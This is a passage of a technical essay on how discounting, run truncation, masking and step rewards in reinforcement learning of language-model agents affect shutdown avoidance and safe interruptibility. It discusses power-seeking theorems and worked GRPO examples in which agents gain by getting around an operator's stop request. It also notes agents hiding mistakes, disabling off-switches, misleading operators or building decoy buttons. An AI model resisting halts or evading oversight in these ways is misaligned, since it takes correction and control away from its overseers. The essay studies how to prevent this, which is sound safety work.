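The theorems so far do not show how many goals would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) address this by counting reward functions. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. They take a reward function, shuffle which states receive which rewards, and ask what an optimal agent would do under each shuffle. A state gives the agent more *power* if an optimal agent starting there does better on average across many reward functions.

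A small made-up example shows how γ affects whether an agent avoids shutdown. The agent can shut down or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it can stay in any room forever. Each state's reward is drawn at random from the same range. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Shutdown is the best of the four final states in only a quarter of reward functions, so the other three quarters favor the corridor. An impatient agent, with γ close to 0, cares only about the next state, which is either shutdown or the corridor, so half of reward functions favor each. With 99 rooms, the patient agent avoids shutdown 99 per cent of the time, while the impatient one still avoids it half the time.

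Turner and colleagues proved a result that holds at every discount factor. If the options that follow one action include an exact copy of those that follow another, with the states relabelled, then at least as many shuffles favor the first action as the second. Impatience therefore does not always remove the tendency to keep options open. But exact copies are hard to find, and the result does not apply to the example above, because the step through the corridor has no counterpart on the shutdown side.

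At γ = 1 they needed to assume much less, because an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless run can ignore what happens before it settles. They showed that such agents tend to avoid shutdown in many common environments. An action that gains strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is slightly below 1, if it is close enough, but they did not prove that the action is also more likely to be optimal there. They also warn that agents with γ near 1 will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but this is a conjecture. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that short-sighted agents might accumulate power that is useful soon, and far-sighted ones power that is useful later, so a lower γ may change the kind of power an agent seeks.

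These results assume agents that act optimally. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends them to many other decision-makers, as long as changing the agent's goal can change its choice. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply the idea to an agent that faces a shutdown choice unlike anything in training. Many goals fit the agent's training equally well, and Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. For every goal that favors shutdown, they swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly. If γ is high enough for the discounted visits to add up to more than one, the swapped goal favors staying on. With n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals favor avoiding shutdown.

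With a higher γ, more states count. For example, if the agent first reaches a state on the tenth step and can then stay there, discounted visits to the state add up to 12.6 at γ = 0.95 but 0.67 at γ = 0.8. The state therefore counts only at the higher γ.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that counting goals in this way can predict behaviour, because training constrains how a model behaves in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. Similarly, a model that has learned to stop when asked may also do so in a new setting.

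Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a further objection by imagining Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If the network is large enough, the counting argument implies that most agents will choose to go there, which would give developers an easy way to retire them. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its own values, so what it would do if those values were shuffled is weak evidence of what it will do.

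These are good reasons not to treat the share of goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown as the probability that a trained model will avoid it. They are weaker objections to the narrower point about discounting. If an agent already has a goal it can pursue only while running, it will give up more to keep running if it is more patient, regardless of how it acquired that goal.

### Habits instead of preferences

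The argument also assumes that the agent values later payoffs and acts on that value consistently. Thornley's agents never choose an option when they prefer another available one. One of Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions is that the agent learns a goal at all. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that enough optimization must turn an agent into one that maximizes expected utility. He also points out that the earlier power-seeking theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of rewards.

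A model trained by reinforcement learning may act from something closer to habit than to a calculation of future rewards. A coding agent learns that when a command fails, it should find the cause and remove it. If it comes across a script that will end its run, it might edit the script as it would fix any other fault, without considering what it would gain by continuing. This behavior would not depend on how much the agent valued later rewards, and a shorter horizon might not prevent it if training rewarded each repair soon after the agent made it. A strong habit of stopping on request could likewise make an agent stop even when a calculation of later rewards favored continuing.

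Habits therefore limit how well the theorems can predict whether an agent will resist interruption. The theorems are more informative about an agent that compares plans by their results, and such an agent can also find a new way to avoid being halted.

Tarsney defends part of the broader argument, concluding that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he also concludes that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A coding agent deciding whether to let an operator end its session is usually far from that situation.

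### When an instruction to stop carries weight

The argument depends on the agent seeing a halt as a loss. *The Veto Variable* (2026) acknowledges that the possibility of human intervention lowers the expected value of the agent's goal only if the agent regards interventions as setbacks rather than corrections. For example, a coding agent that wants to give the user a working project is better off being stopped if it is about to delete the wrong files.

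Thorstad gives the example of a dog with something foul in its mouth. The dog would rather eat it than drop it, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather do so. A request to stop can change an agent's choice in a similar way. The request is evidence that continuing will do harm the agent had not foreseen. It can also matter in itself, because an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and getting around it. Such an agent does not meet the First Theorem's condition that the agent be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button.

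*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) presents a formal model in which the instruction to shut down is part of the human preferences the agent tries to satisfy. But an agent that serves people's preferences may still think it knows better than the person who can shut it down. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI system each have information the other lacks. Giving either one more information can make the system defer to the human more often or less often.

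A patient agent can have more reason to stop when asked if it treats the request as a warning that continuing would cause harm. If continuing would break the user's project 20 turns later, an agent with γ = 1 counts that harm in full, while one with γ = 0.8 counts about 1 per cent of it. Shortening the patient agent's horizon would therefore weaken its reason to comply.

Developers could try to train a direct aversion to tampering by giving an agent less reward whenever it blocks the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that appeared in training, and later mislead the operator, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when tampering would bring an unusually large gain. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient agent will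 put more effort into finding a new method and give up more to secure the gain.

Thorstad replies that there is a large gap between sometimes failing to do what people want and ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is a fair reply to the argument he addresses, but it is less reassuring about ordinary interruptions. An agent can care a lot about what its user wants and still finish one more step after being told to stop, especially if it thinks the user would want the result. Experiments also suggest that the wording of the instruction makes a large difference.

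### An interruption just before the payoff

The case for short horizons looks strongest when the payoff is far away. If the halt comes two turns before a payoff of 1, avoiding it is still worth 0.90 at γ = 0.95, 0.64 at γ = 0.8, and the full 1 under a hard horizon of ten turns. Only a horizon of less than two turns entirely removes the agent's motive to avoid the halt.

An agent's motive to prevent a halt depends on how many turns separate the last turn on which it can still do so from the reward it would lose. Suppose an agent with a ten-turn horizon will be rewarded for finishing a patch at turn 60. It gains nothing from disabling a halt due at turn 40, even if it can wait until turn 39 to do so. If the halt is due at turn 55, the finished patch is within its horizon and the motive is at full strength. A short horizon therefore confines the motive to the last part of a task. If the agent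 also earns reward along the way, a payoff may be close enough to create the motive at almost any point.

Operators cannot arrange to intervene only when the payoff is distant. They often have the most reason to step in just before the agent does something irreversible, such as sending a message to the wrong person, and that action may be the one that completes the task. A horizon short enough to remove the agent's reason to resist at that point would also prevent it from doing much useful work. Thornley expects that an agent that cared only about the next step would look to people as if it were "flailing wildly".

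## Cutting runs short, and how to score a run that was cut

The most direct way to shorten an agent's horizon is to limit the length of each run. How well this works depends on how the developer scores a run that hits the limit. Developers face the same problem when a person stops a run, and the score they choose affects whether the agent learns to resist being stopped.

### Finishing and running out

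The prime-number run ended because the agent issued its submit command. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this *termination*, meaning that the task was over and no more reward was available. If the agent had still been editing when it reached Golubev and colleagues' turn limit, the software would have stopped the run before the task was finished. This is called *truncation*, and limits on tokens or clock time also cause it.

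A truncated run gives the developer little evidence of whether the agent would have succeeded. It may have been one command away from passing, or it may have had no chance. One option is to score the run zero, as if it had failed. Training then favors finishing in time, but it also discourages good work that was slow, including work that paused for a person's approval.

Another option is to *mask* the run, which means leaving it out of the update. Its actions become neither more nor less likely, so the agent learns nothing from the run, not even that it took too long.

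The developer can also add an estimate, usually from a critic, of the reward the run would have earned after the cut. This is called *bootstrapping*, and it trains the agent to act as if the run continued past the limit.

How a developer scores a truncated run can decide whether its last turn is penalized or credited. Suppose a critic estimates the run's chance of passing at 0.6 before that turn and 0.7 after it, with γ = 1. If the developer scores the run zero, δ for the turn is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. If the developer uses the critic's estimate instead, δ is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1.

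### Short training runs, long behaviour

This problem is older than language-model agents. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argued that how to score a run that was cut depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent needs to know how much time is left. If the limit is only there to make training more convenient, the algorithm should add the estimated value of the state where the run stopped.

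They illustrated this with a small grid in which one corner gives a reward of 50, the opposite corner gives 20 and each move subtracts 1. Every run stops after three steps. An agent that treated the limit as an ordinary ending, and could not see the time, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far to reach. An agent that could see the time went for the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed put. An agent trained with the missing value filled in learned to head for the 50-point corner from anywhere on the grid, although three steps were often too few to reach it.

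The team also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. When the robot could see the time, it hopped efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the limit to gain a little distance. When the team filled in the missing value, a robot trained on runs of a few hundred steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

The hopping robot shows that an agent's horizon can be longer than its training runs. No run lasted long enough to show the effect of an action a thousand steps later, but the critic's estimates still gave actions credit for rewards expected after the cut. A developer who wants a short horizon therefore has to check both the time limit and how the algorithm treats truncation.

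Showing an agent its deadline also has a drawback, because the agent may take more risks when time is short. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tests, a car is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit in time. Waiting moves it up one place half the time. Overtaking works 80 per cent of the time but carries a 10 per cent risk of a crash. The agent that could see the time learned to vary how often it overtook depending on the time and distance left. A coding agent with two turns left might similarly skip its tests and submit.

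*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) deals with truncation in robot training by letting runs continue until the missing reward is negligible. If each step can earn at most r, the reward missing after n extra steps is at most rγⁿ/(1 − γ). Reducing this bound to 1 per cent of the largest possible total takes about 90 extra steps at γ = 0.95 and about 460 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, no number of extra steps is guaranteed to be enough. Language-model agents often train at γ = 1 with a single reward at the end, so truncation can remove the entire reward. GRPO also has no critic to estimate the missing reward, so in practice its users choose between scoring a truncated run as zero, penalising it or masking it.

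### Masking answers that run over a token limit

Most of the evidence on this choice comes from models that write one long answer to a mathematics problem within a token limit. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system based on GRPO, popularised masking under the name *overlong filtering*. The system had usually penalised truncated answers, but this penalises sound reasoning for its length alone and can give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid.

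Whether masking helps seems to depend on what the limit cuts off. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 and helped much less at 20,000. Many of the answers cut off at 8,000 tokens still contained sensible reasoning, while many of those cut off at 20,000 had fallen into repetition or could not stop. Masking also made answers shorter at 8,000 tokens and longer at 20,000.

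Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained in stages. At the start of the 8K stage, about 30 per cent of answers ran over the limit, and masking them worked noticeably better than giving them a negative reward. The advantage shrank at 16K and had nearly gone at 24K. At 32K the penalty did better, as these scores from two mathematics competitions and two sets of coding problems show:

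| Test | Masked | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The mathematics gaps are small. The team puts the standard deviation of a single AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The 2.9-point gap on the newer coding problems is more convincing. The team says the penalised model did better because the penalty taught it to be concise enough to finish within 32K tokens. It stayed ahead when the team doubled the limit at test time, though by only 0.3 to 0.6 points on the mathematics tests.

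Other teams have had worse results with masking. *UloRL* (2025) reports that masking made outputs lengthen rapidly, so the team gave truncated answers a score of zero. In *VL Norm* (2025), masking produced the longest answers of the methods compared on a number puzzle, probably because answers that ran over the limit were no longer penalized, and it did not improve accuracy.

When *EasyPPO* (2026) left truncated runs out of both the policy update and the critic's training, almost every run eventually hit the limit. Leaving them out of the policy update alone, so that they still counted toward the baseline, was the most stable choice and gave the best overall score.

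For example, suppose half of all runs finish and 60 per cent of those pass. A critic trained only on finished runs predicts 0.6, so finished runs have an average advantage of zero and training does not favor finishing. If the critic is also trained on the truncated runs, scored zero, it predicts 0.3. Finished runs then have an average advantage of +0.3, so training favors finishing even though the truncated runs are masked from the policy update.

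### Turn limits and restarts in agents

Agents that use tools run into turn limits as well as token limits. *Video-o3* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by repeatedly choosing a segment to examine more closely. It allowed six turns during training and masked any run that went over. It calculated each run's advantage against the mean of the whole group, then multiplied the advantage of each over-limit run by zero, so masked runs still counted toward the baseline, as they do in the more stable version of *EasyPPO*.

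Besides masking, the team used the reward to control length. A correct answer earns a bonus, which shrinks by 5 per cent for every tool call beyond a reference number. When they removed this reduction, the number of turns grew out of control, and runs often hit the limit at test time without an answer. The finished agent still did better when allowed more turns, scoring 67.4 per cent on one set of video questions with a limit of two turns, 69.5 with four and 72.1 with eight.

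*LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) tested restarting long runs of a web-search agent, which often rewords a query many times before it finds anything useful. When an attempt reached 32,768 tokens without an answer, the software discarded it and started again from the original question, up to three times per run. The training update used only the last attempt.

Training with restarts lowered accuracy on one set of search questions by 2.3 percentage points, left it unchanged on another and raised it by 1.9 points on a third. With restarts switched off at test time, the agent trained with them produced fewer extremely long responses, although training had never penalised the discarded attempts. One likely reason is that an attempt usually had to finish within the limit to earn credit.

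A limit that is too tight can do much more damage. When Nong and colleagues cut the total context from 128K to 64K tokens, the share of runs with a valid answer fell from 99.9 to 67.0 per cent, and accuracy on the first set of questions fell from 59.8 to 22.8 per cent. During training, runs kept hitting the limit, and then the agent's responses and tool use dropped sharply. The reward fell almost to zero, so the agent was giving up rather than searching more efficiently.

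### When a person ends the run

A person who halts an agent also cuts its run short. Suppose a group has eight runs on one coding task. In four, an operator asks the agent to stop and it does. In two, the operator asks it to stop, but it gets around the request, keeps working and passes the tests. The operator leaves the other two alone, and one of them passes. These results are invented, and the advantages below are derived from the GRPO formula without dividing by the standard deviation.

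| Treatment | Mean | Accepting | Resisting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted halts scored zero | 0.375 | −0.375 | +0.625 | 1 |
| Accepted halts masked but kept in the mean | 0.375 | 0 | +0.625 | 0.625 |
| Accepted halts masked and left out of the mean | 0.75 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every run with a stop request masked and left out | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is the advantage of resisting a halt request minus the advantage of accepting it. For a given number of runs in the update, a larger gap shifts the agent more strongly toward resisting. Scoring accepted halts as failures gives the largest gap. Masking those runs removes the penalty for accepting but leaves a reward for resisting.

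Keeping masked runs in the mean, as Zeng and colleagues do for runs over the turn limit, helps when the aim is to get an agent to finish. Applied to human interruptions, the same rule would reward the agent for getting past the operator to finish. Zeng and colleagues also divide the update by the number of unmasked runs. Here that would double the weight of each remaining run, so training would push the agent toward resisting 25% more strongly than if accepted halts had scored zero.

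Leaving accepted halts out of the mean as well is equivalent to giving each one the average score of the other runs, which is 0.75 here. Resisting still has a positive average advantage because both runs that resisted passed, while only one of the two uninterrupted runs did. If one of the resisting runs had failed, the average advantage of resisting would have been zero. But an agent has the most to gain from resisting when it is close to finishing, so runs that resist may well pass more often than average.

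Masking can also hide failed resistance. If an agent tries to disable the halt and the operator stops it anyway, a rule that masks all truncated runs will mask that run. The agent is then not penalized for failed attempts, but it can still be rewarded for successful ones.

A developer can remove the tilt by masking every run in which the operator asked the agent to stop, whether or not the agent complied. In the example, this leaves only the two uninterrupted runs, so the update doesn't teach the agent to accept or resist stop requests. But it discards the other six runs, including all the work done before the requests. It also doesn't help if the agent can influence whether a request comes. If operators mostly stop runs that are visibly going wrong, an agent can gain by hiding its mistakes. Sending stop requests at random times during training would remove that incentive.

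Filling in the missing reward would keep more of the data. Pardo and colleagues note that their method applies to any early ending that doesn't come from the task itself, which would include a halt by an operator. If the estimate for each accepted halt were 1, matching what the resisting runs went on to earn, accepting and resisting would both have an advantage of +0.125. An estimate of 0.5 would leave a gap of 0.5 between them, twice as large as with masking outside the mean. An estimate that was too high would make being halted attractive. The critic would also have to learn from uninterrupted runs, because if it had learned from halted runs scored zero, its prediction would drop as soon as a stop request appeared.

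A developer could instead penalise resistance directly, but this again raises Thornley's worry that the agent will learn to avoid only the methods of resistance that the developer detects during training.

### Algorithms that do not learn to avoid interruption

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked which learning algorithms teach an agent neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, points out that if shutdown means a return of zero, an agent gains by avoiding it when it expects positive reward and by seeking it when it expects negative reward. For example, a long run that is bound to fail under Golubev and colleagues' length deduction would score better if an operator halted it and it received a zero.

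In research on safe interruptibility, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's chosen action with one the operator wants. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates an earlier definition, under which learning is safely interruptible if the agent, despite the interruptions, eventually learns a policy that would earn the most reward if it were never interrupted again. The chance of interruption must stay below 1 during learning so that the agent can still explore, but it can approach 1 over time.

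Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property and that a related algorithm, Sarsa, can easily be modified to have it. Suppose an agent reaches a point where carrying on is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, and an operator forces it to stop half the time. Q-learning values the step that led there by the best action available next, so it assigns that step 1 however often the operator intervenes. A version of Sarsa that uses the action actually carried out assigns it 0.5. If a detour around the operator is worth 0.8, this version of Sarsa learns to take it, but Q-learning does not.

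*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extends this analysis with a formal model of agents whose chosen actions someone else can override. According to the summary in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, agents trained with Q-learning ignore the overrides, as do agents trained with a version of Sarsa that uses the agent's own choice of action. Agents trained with a version that uses the replacement action take into account how overrides affect later steps, and they try to disable the off-switch.

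Whether Q-learning learns to avoid a halt depends on how the software records it. If the software recorded the halt as an ordinary end to the task with no reward, the estimated value of the preceding action would fall, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the halt too. Pardo and colleagues warned about the same mistake in runs cut off by a time limit rather than by an operator.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO and PPO, as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification can sometimes make them so. Masking runs that were halted by a stop request and filling in the reward those runs missed are both meant to keep a halt from counting as a failure.

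An agent doesn't need a short horizon to meet Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility. The definition concerns how interruptions affect what the agent learns, not how much it values the future, so an agent with γ = 0.999 could meet it as well as one with γ = 0.8. But if an update teaches the agent nothing about interruptions, it cannot correct a tendency to resist them that the agent picked up elsewhere, such as a habit of removing obstacles.

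## Reward at each step or at the end, and how fast later reward fades

Whatever the length of a run, developers must choose when the agent receives reward and how much of that reward counts toward earlier actions. These choices are easy to confuse. Rewarding an agent after every turn does not make it short-sighted if the algorithm also credits each turn with all the reward that follows. More frequent reward mainly makes it easier to distinguish good turns from bad ones during training. The agent's incentive to look ahead depends on which later rewards count toward a turn's credit and how steeply the algorithm discounts them.

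### One score for every turn

*EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on simulated household and science tasks with an undiscounted outcome reward, so more than 30 turns could receive the same return regardless of what each contributed.

This can reinforce a mistake. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, break down the difference between a run's result and the average result, as seen from any one turn:

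result − average = (result − chance after the turn) + (chance after − chance before) + (chance before − average)

Here "chance" means the probability that the run will succeed. A turn is responsible only for the change in that probability during the turn. The rest of the outcome comes from earlier turns or later events, including luck.

For example, suppose 30 per cent of runs succeed, and one run has reached a point where its chance of success is 80 per cent. The agent then deletes a file it needs, which lowers the chance to 60 per cent, but the run succeeds anyway. The deletion contributed −0.2, but the run beat the average by 0.7, so an algorithm that gives every turn the run's advantage will make the deletion more likely.

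Training can assign credit to individual turns without rewarding each one. Li and colleagues start several copies of the agent from the same point in a run, let each choose its own next turn and continue to the end, and then compare the final scores. The copies share the same earlier turns, so those turns don't affect the comparison. A critic serves a similar purpose. Both approaches use only an outcome reward and keep the credit horizon at the full length of the run.

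### Paying for progress as it happens

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, pay the agent for progress instead. Their main tests use AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out a user's requests. Automatic checks decide at the end of a run whether the agent has done what the user asked. During training, the team also runs these checks after every turn and records the share that pass as the agent's progress, Φ (phi), which starts at 0 and can rise to 1. The reward for turn t is

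rₜ = c(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

where c is 0.5. A run that completes the task earns a further 1 at the end.

In the team's worked example, a user wants to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off two others, called Gym and Work. Each alarm has one check. The table shows a successful run, with returns at γ = 0.95 calculated with the same formula.

| Turn | Progress afterwards | Own reward | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.95 |
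|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the alarm list | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| 2. Moves the wake-up alarm | 1/3 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 3. Turns off Gym | 2/3 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| 4. Turns off Work | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 5. Declares the task complete | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reading the list earns nothing by itself. If training credited each turn with its own reward alone, the agent would have no reason to look before acting. At γ = 1, however, reading the list has a return of 1.5, because it receives credit for all three alarms and for completing the task. The return at γ = 1 simplifies to

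Gₜ = R + c(Φ_T − Φₜ₋₁)

where R is the final 1 or 0 and Φ_T is the progress at the end of the run. The formula depends on how the run ends, so training still rewards the agent for looking that far.

The extra detail helps because it distinguishes some failed runs from others. An outcome reward gives 0 both to an agent that fixes two alarms but forgets Work and to one that reads the list and gives up. Progress rewards give the first agent a total of 0.33 and the second 0. GRPO learned nothing from a group in which every attempt failed, but 55 per cent of such groups in training the smallest model, and 39 per cent for the middle one, contained differences in progress that ProCredit could use.

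Ma and colleagues also tried adding the final progress to each run's total score and giving every turn the same credit. Models trained with progress credited to the turns where it occurred completed 2 to 6 percentage points more of the main test tasks, depending on model size.

More frequent reward does not reliably help, though. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play text adventure games with PPO. It succeeded 41 per cent of the time when reward came only at the end, and 58 per cent when it came at almost every step. With a reward about every three steps, it succeeded 29 per cent of the time, no better than before training. With RLOO, a group-based algorithm, the success rate was 35 per cent with reward at the end and 55 per cent with either of the more frequent schedules.

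A developer can also give partial credit in a single score at the end of an episode, without rewarding earlier steps. On software tasks, Wang and Ammanabrolu found that an agent trained with GRPO succeeded 22 per cent of the time when the reward was the share of tests passed, compared with 4 per cent when it earned a reward only for passing all of them. They tested it on only 25 tasks, but the gap is large.

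### Step rewards that cancel out

Rewarding intermediate steps can teach an agent to aim for them instead of the final result. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics chips. When they rewarded code just for compiling or running, the model over-optimized for those steps, for example by writing code that compiled but gave wrong answers.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of step reward that avoids this problem, known as *potential-based shaping*. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and adds this to the reward at each step:

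γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Suppose γ is 1 and the agent passes through states with potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The added rewards are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5. They sum to 0.7, which is the difference between the last potential and the first. The agent therefore cannot earn more by undoing its work and repeating it. In the alarm task, turning Gym back on would subtract the same amount of reward that turning it off had added.

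The potentials also cancel when γ is below 1, because each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts at the same discount. If the potential at the end of the run is 0, only one term is left:

return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(sₜ)

Φ(sₜ) depends only on the state before the agent acts, so it is the same for every action available in that state. Shaping therefore leaves the differences in value between actions unchanged, however far in the future they arise.

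This also applies to resisting interruption. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent is at a potential of 0.4 at turn 30. It can disable a halt and pass the tests at turn 60, scoring 1, or accept the halt and score 0. With shaping, disabling the halt has a return of 0.6 and accepting it has a return of −0.4. The gap is 1, the same as with a single score at the end, though step rewards of this kind may help the agent discover it sooner.

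Ma and colleagues depart from the standard method by keeping the final progress in the score. Setting it to 0 would take back all the partial credit on the last turn, and there would again be no way to compare runs in groups where every run failed. They prove that a successful run still scores at least 1 more than any failed run of the same task. If some policy can complete the task every time, the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward. If none can, the agent may give up some chance of finishing for more partial progress.

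### TRACE and the search agent

Many tasks have no checks that a developer can run halfway through. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found a substitute for agents that research questions with short, known answers, using up to 60 tool calls. After each call, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely it would be to write the correct answer, given everything the agent has found so far. Let dₖ be the gap that remains after k calls, measured as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

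δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Halving the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, whether it shrinks from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A search that turns up nothing useful earns about 0, and one that widens the gap earns a negative amount. The credits for the whole run add up to log(d₀/d_T), where d_T is the gap after the last call. This total depends only on the first and last gaps, so the agent cannot increase it by adding redundant searches.

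These credits are an example of potential-based shaping with γ = 1. If the algorithm credited each call with the sum of its own δ and all later ones, the call's return would be log(dₖ/d_T), which again depends on the end of the run.

In practice, Tao and colleagues used a shorter horizon for these credits. A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer doesn't become likely until the agent opens one, so each call receives a weighted average of its own δ and those of the next two calls. With γ = 0.8, the weights are about 41, 33 and 26 per cent. The total step credit is no longer determined exactly by the endpoints. Every tool call also receives the run's full outcome advantage, which the team weighted more heavily than the step credit, so a first search can still earn credit for a correct answer 50 calls later.

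On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, the method raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.0 per cent to 35.6 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 36.4 to 42.6 with a 30-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, the team also varied how far ahead the step credits extended. The model scored 30.0 without step credits, 34.7 and 35.6 at two moderate settings, and 28.9 at the longest. Tao and colleagues suggest that a long window adds noise from later calls that are largely unrelated to the current one. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences are weak evidence, but the drop at the longest setting is large enough to take seriously.

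### The effective horizon

Discounting changes how much later reward counts, even when the agent receives the same rewards. If the only reward, R, comes at the end of a run of T turns, the return at turn t is γᵀ⁻ᵗR, which is R multiplied by γ once for each remaining turn.

A common rule of thumb converts γ into a number of turns, called the *effective horizon*. It equals 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. A discounted reward of 1 on every turn forever gives the same return as an undiscounted reward of 1 on each of the next 1/(1 − γ) turns and nothing afterwards.

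| γ | Effective horizon in turns | Weight of reward 10 turns away | Weight of reward 50 turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 1 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still have some weight. The horizon is a poor guide to tasks with a single reward at the end, because there is no earlier reward to outweigh the late one. Training on a successful run still makes its early turns more likely, but discounting makes the increase smaller. In these tasks, discounting has its clearest effect when the agent can choose whether to reach the reward sooner or later.

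### Discounting by the token or by the turn

Counting steps in tokens instead of turns makes the effective horizon much shorter for the same discount factor γ. If an agent writes 500 tokens per turn, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 turns when applied per turn, but only a fifth of a turn when applied per token. Matching a discount of 0.99 per turn would require a γ of about 0.99998 per token.

Discounting by the token also penalises writing at length. The formula that Li and colleagues use multiplies the value of everything after a turn by γ once for each token in that turn. With γ at 0.9999, 100 tokens of reasoning reduce later reward by 1 per cent and 2,000 tokens reduce it by 18 per cent, even if the agent takes the same number of actions. Discounting by the turn would reduce later reward by the same amount in both cases.

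*VETTA* estimates advantages separately over turns and over the tokens the agent wrote, skipping the environment's replies, and gives each estimate its own γ and λ. The turn estimate sets the overall credit for a response, and the token estimate redistributes credit within it. A developer could then keep a long horizon across turns while using different settings for the tokens within each turn. *Turn-PPO* (2025) uses the turn as the unit for PPO, and notes that other teams have also found that this usually works better, especially on long and complex tasks.

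### The length tax

Ma and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of discounting in language-model agents. They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models, on 90 AppWorld tasks, with eight attempts per task and up to 50 turns per attempt. They compared γ = 1 with γ = 0.95 for assigning credit to each turn, and ran each setting three times independently. The table gives the average share of 168 test tasks that each version completed.

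| Model size | GRPO | ProCredit, γ = 1 | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3% | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion | 72.8% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 75.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% |

At the two larger sizes, discounting lowered scores by more than the progress rewards had raised them. It also made training less predictable, raising the standard deviation between runs of the largest model from 0.9 to 7.4 points. The 3-point loss at the smallest size could be chance, but the losses of 10 and 13 points at the larger sizes are harder to attribute to chance. GiGPO, an earlier group-based method, showed a similar pattern when given the same progress rewards. Removing discounting, by raising γ from 0.95 to 1, made almost no difference at the smallest size but raised GiGPO's score from 69.8 to 75.3 per cent at the middle size and from 57.0 to 74.4 per cent at the largest.

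They explain this by what they call a *length tax*. Suppose the agent adds a turn that doesn't change the environment, such as rereading a file. Every later reward then arrives one turn later, so each turn before the added one loses a fraction 1 − γ of its credit for those rewards. The loss is 5 per cent per added turn at γ = 0.95 and zero at γ = 1.

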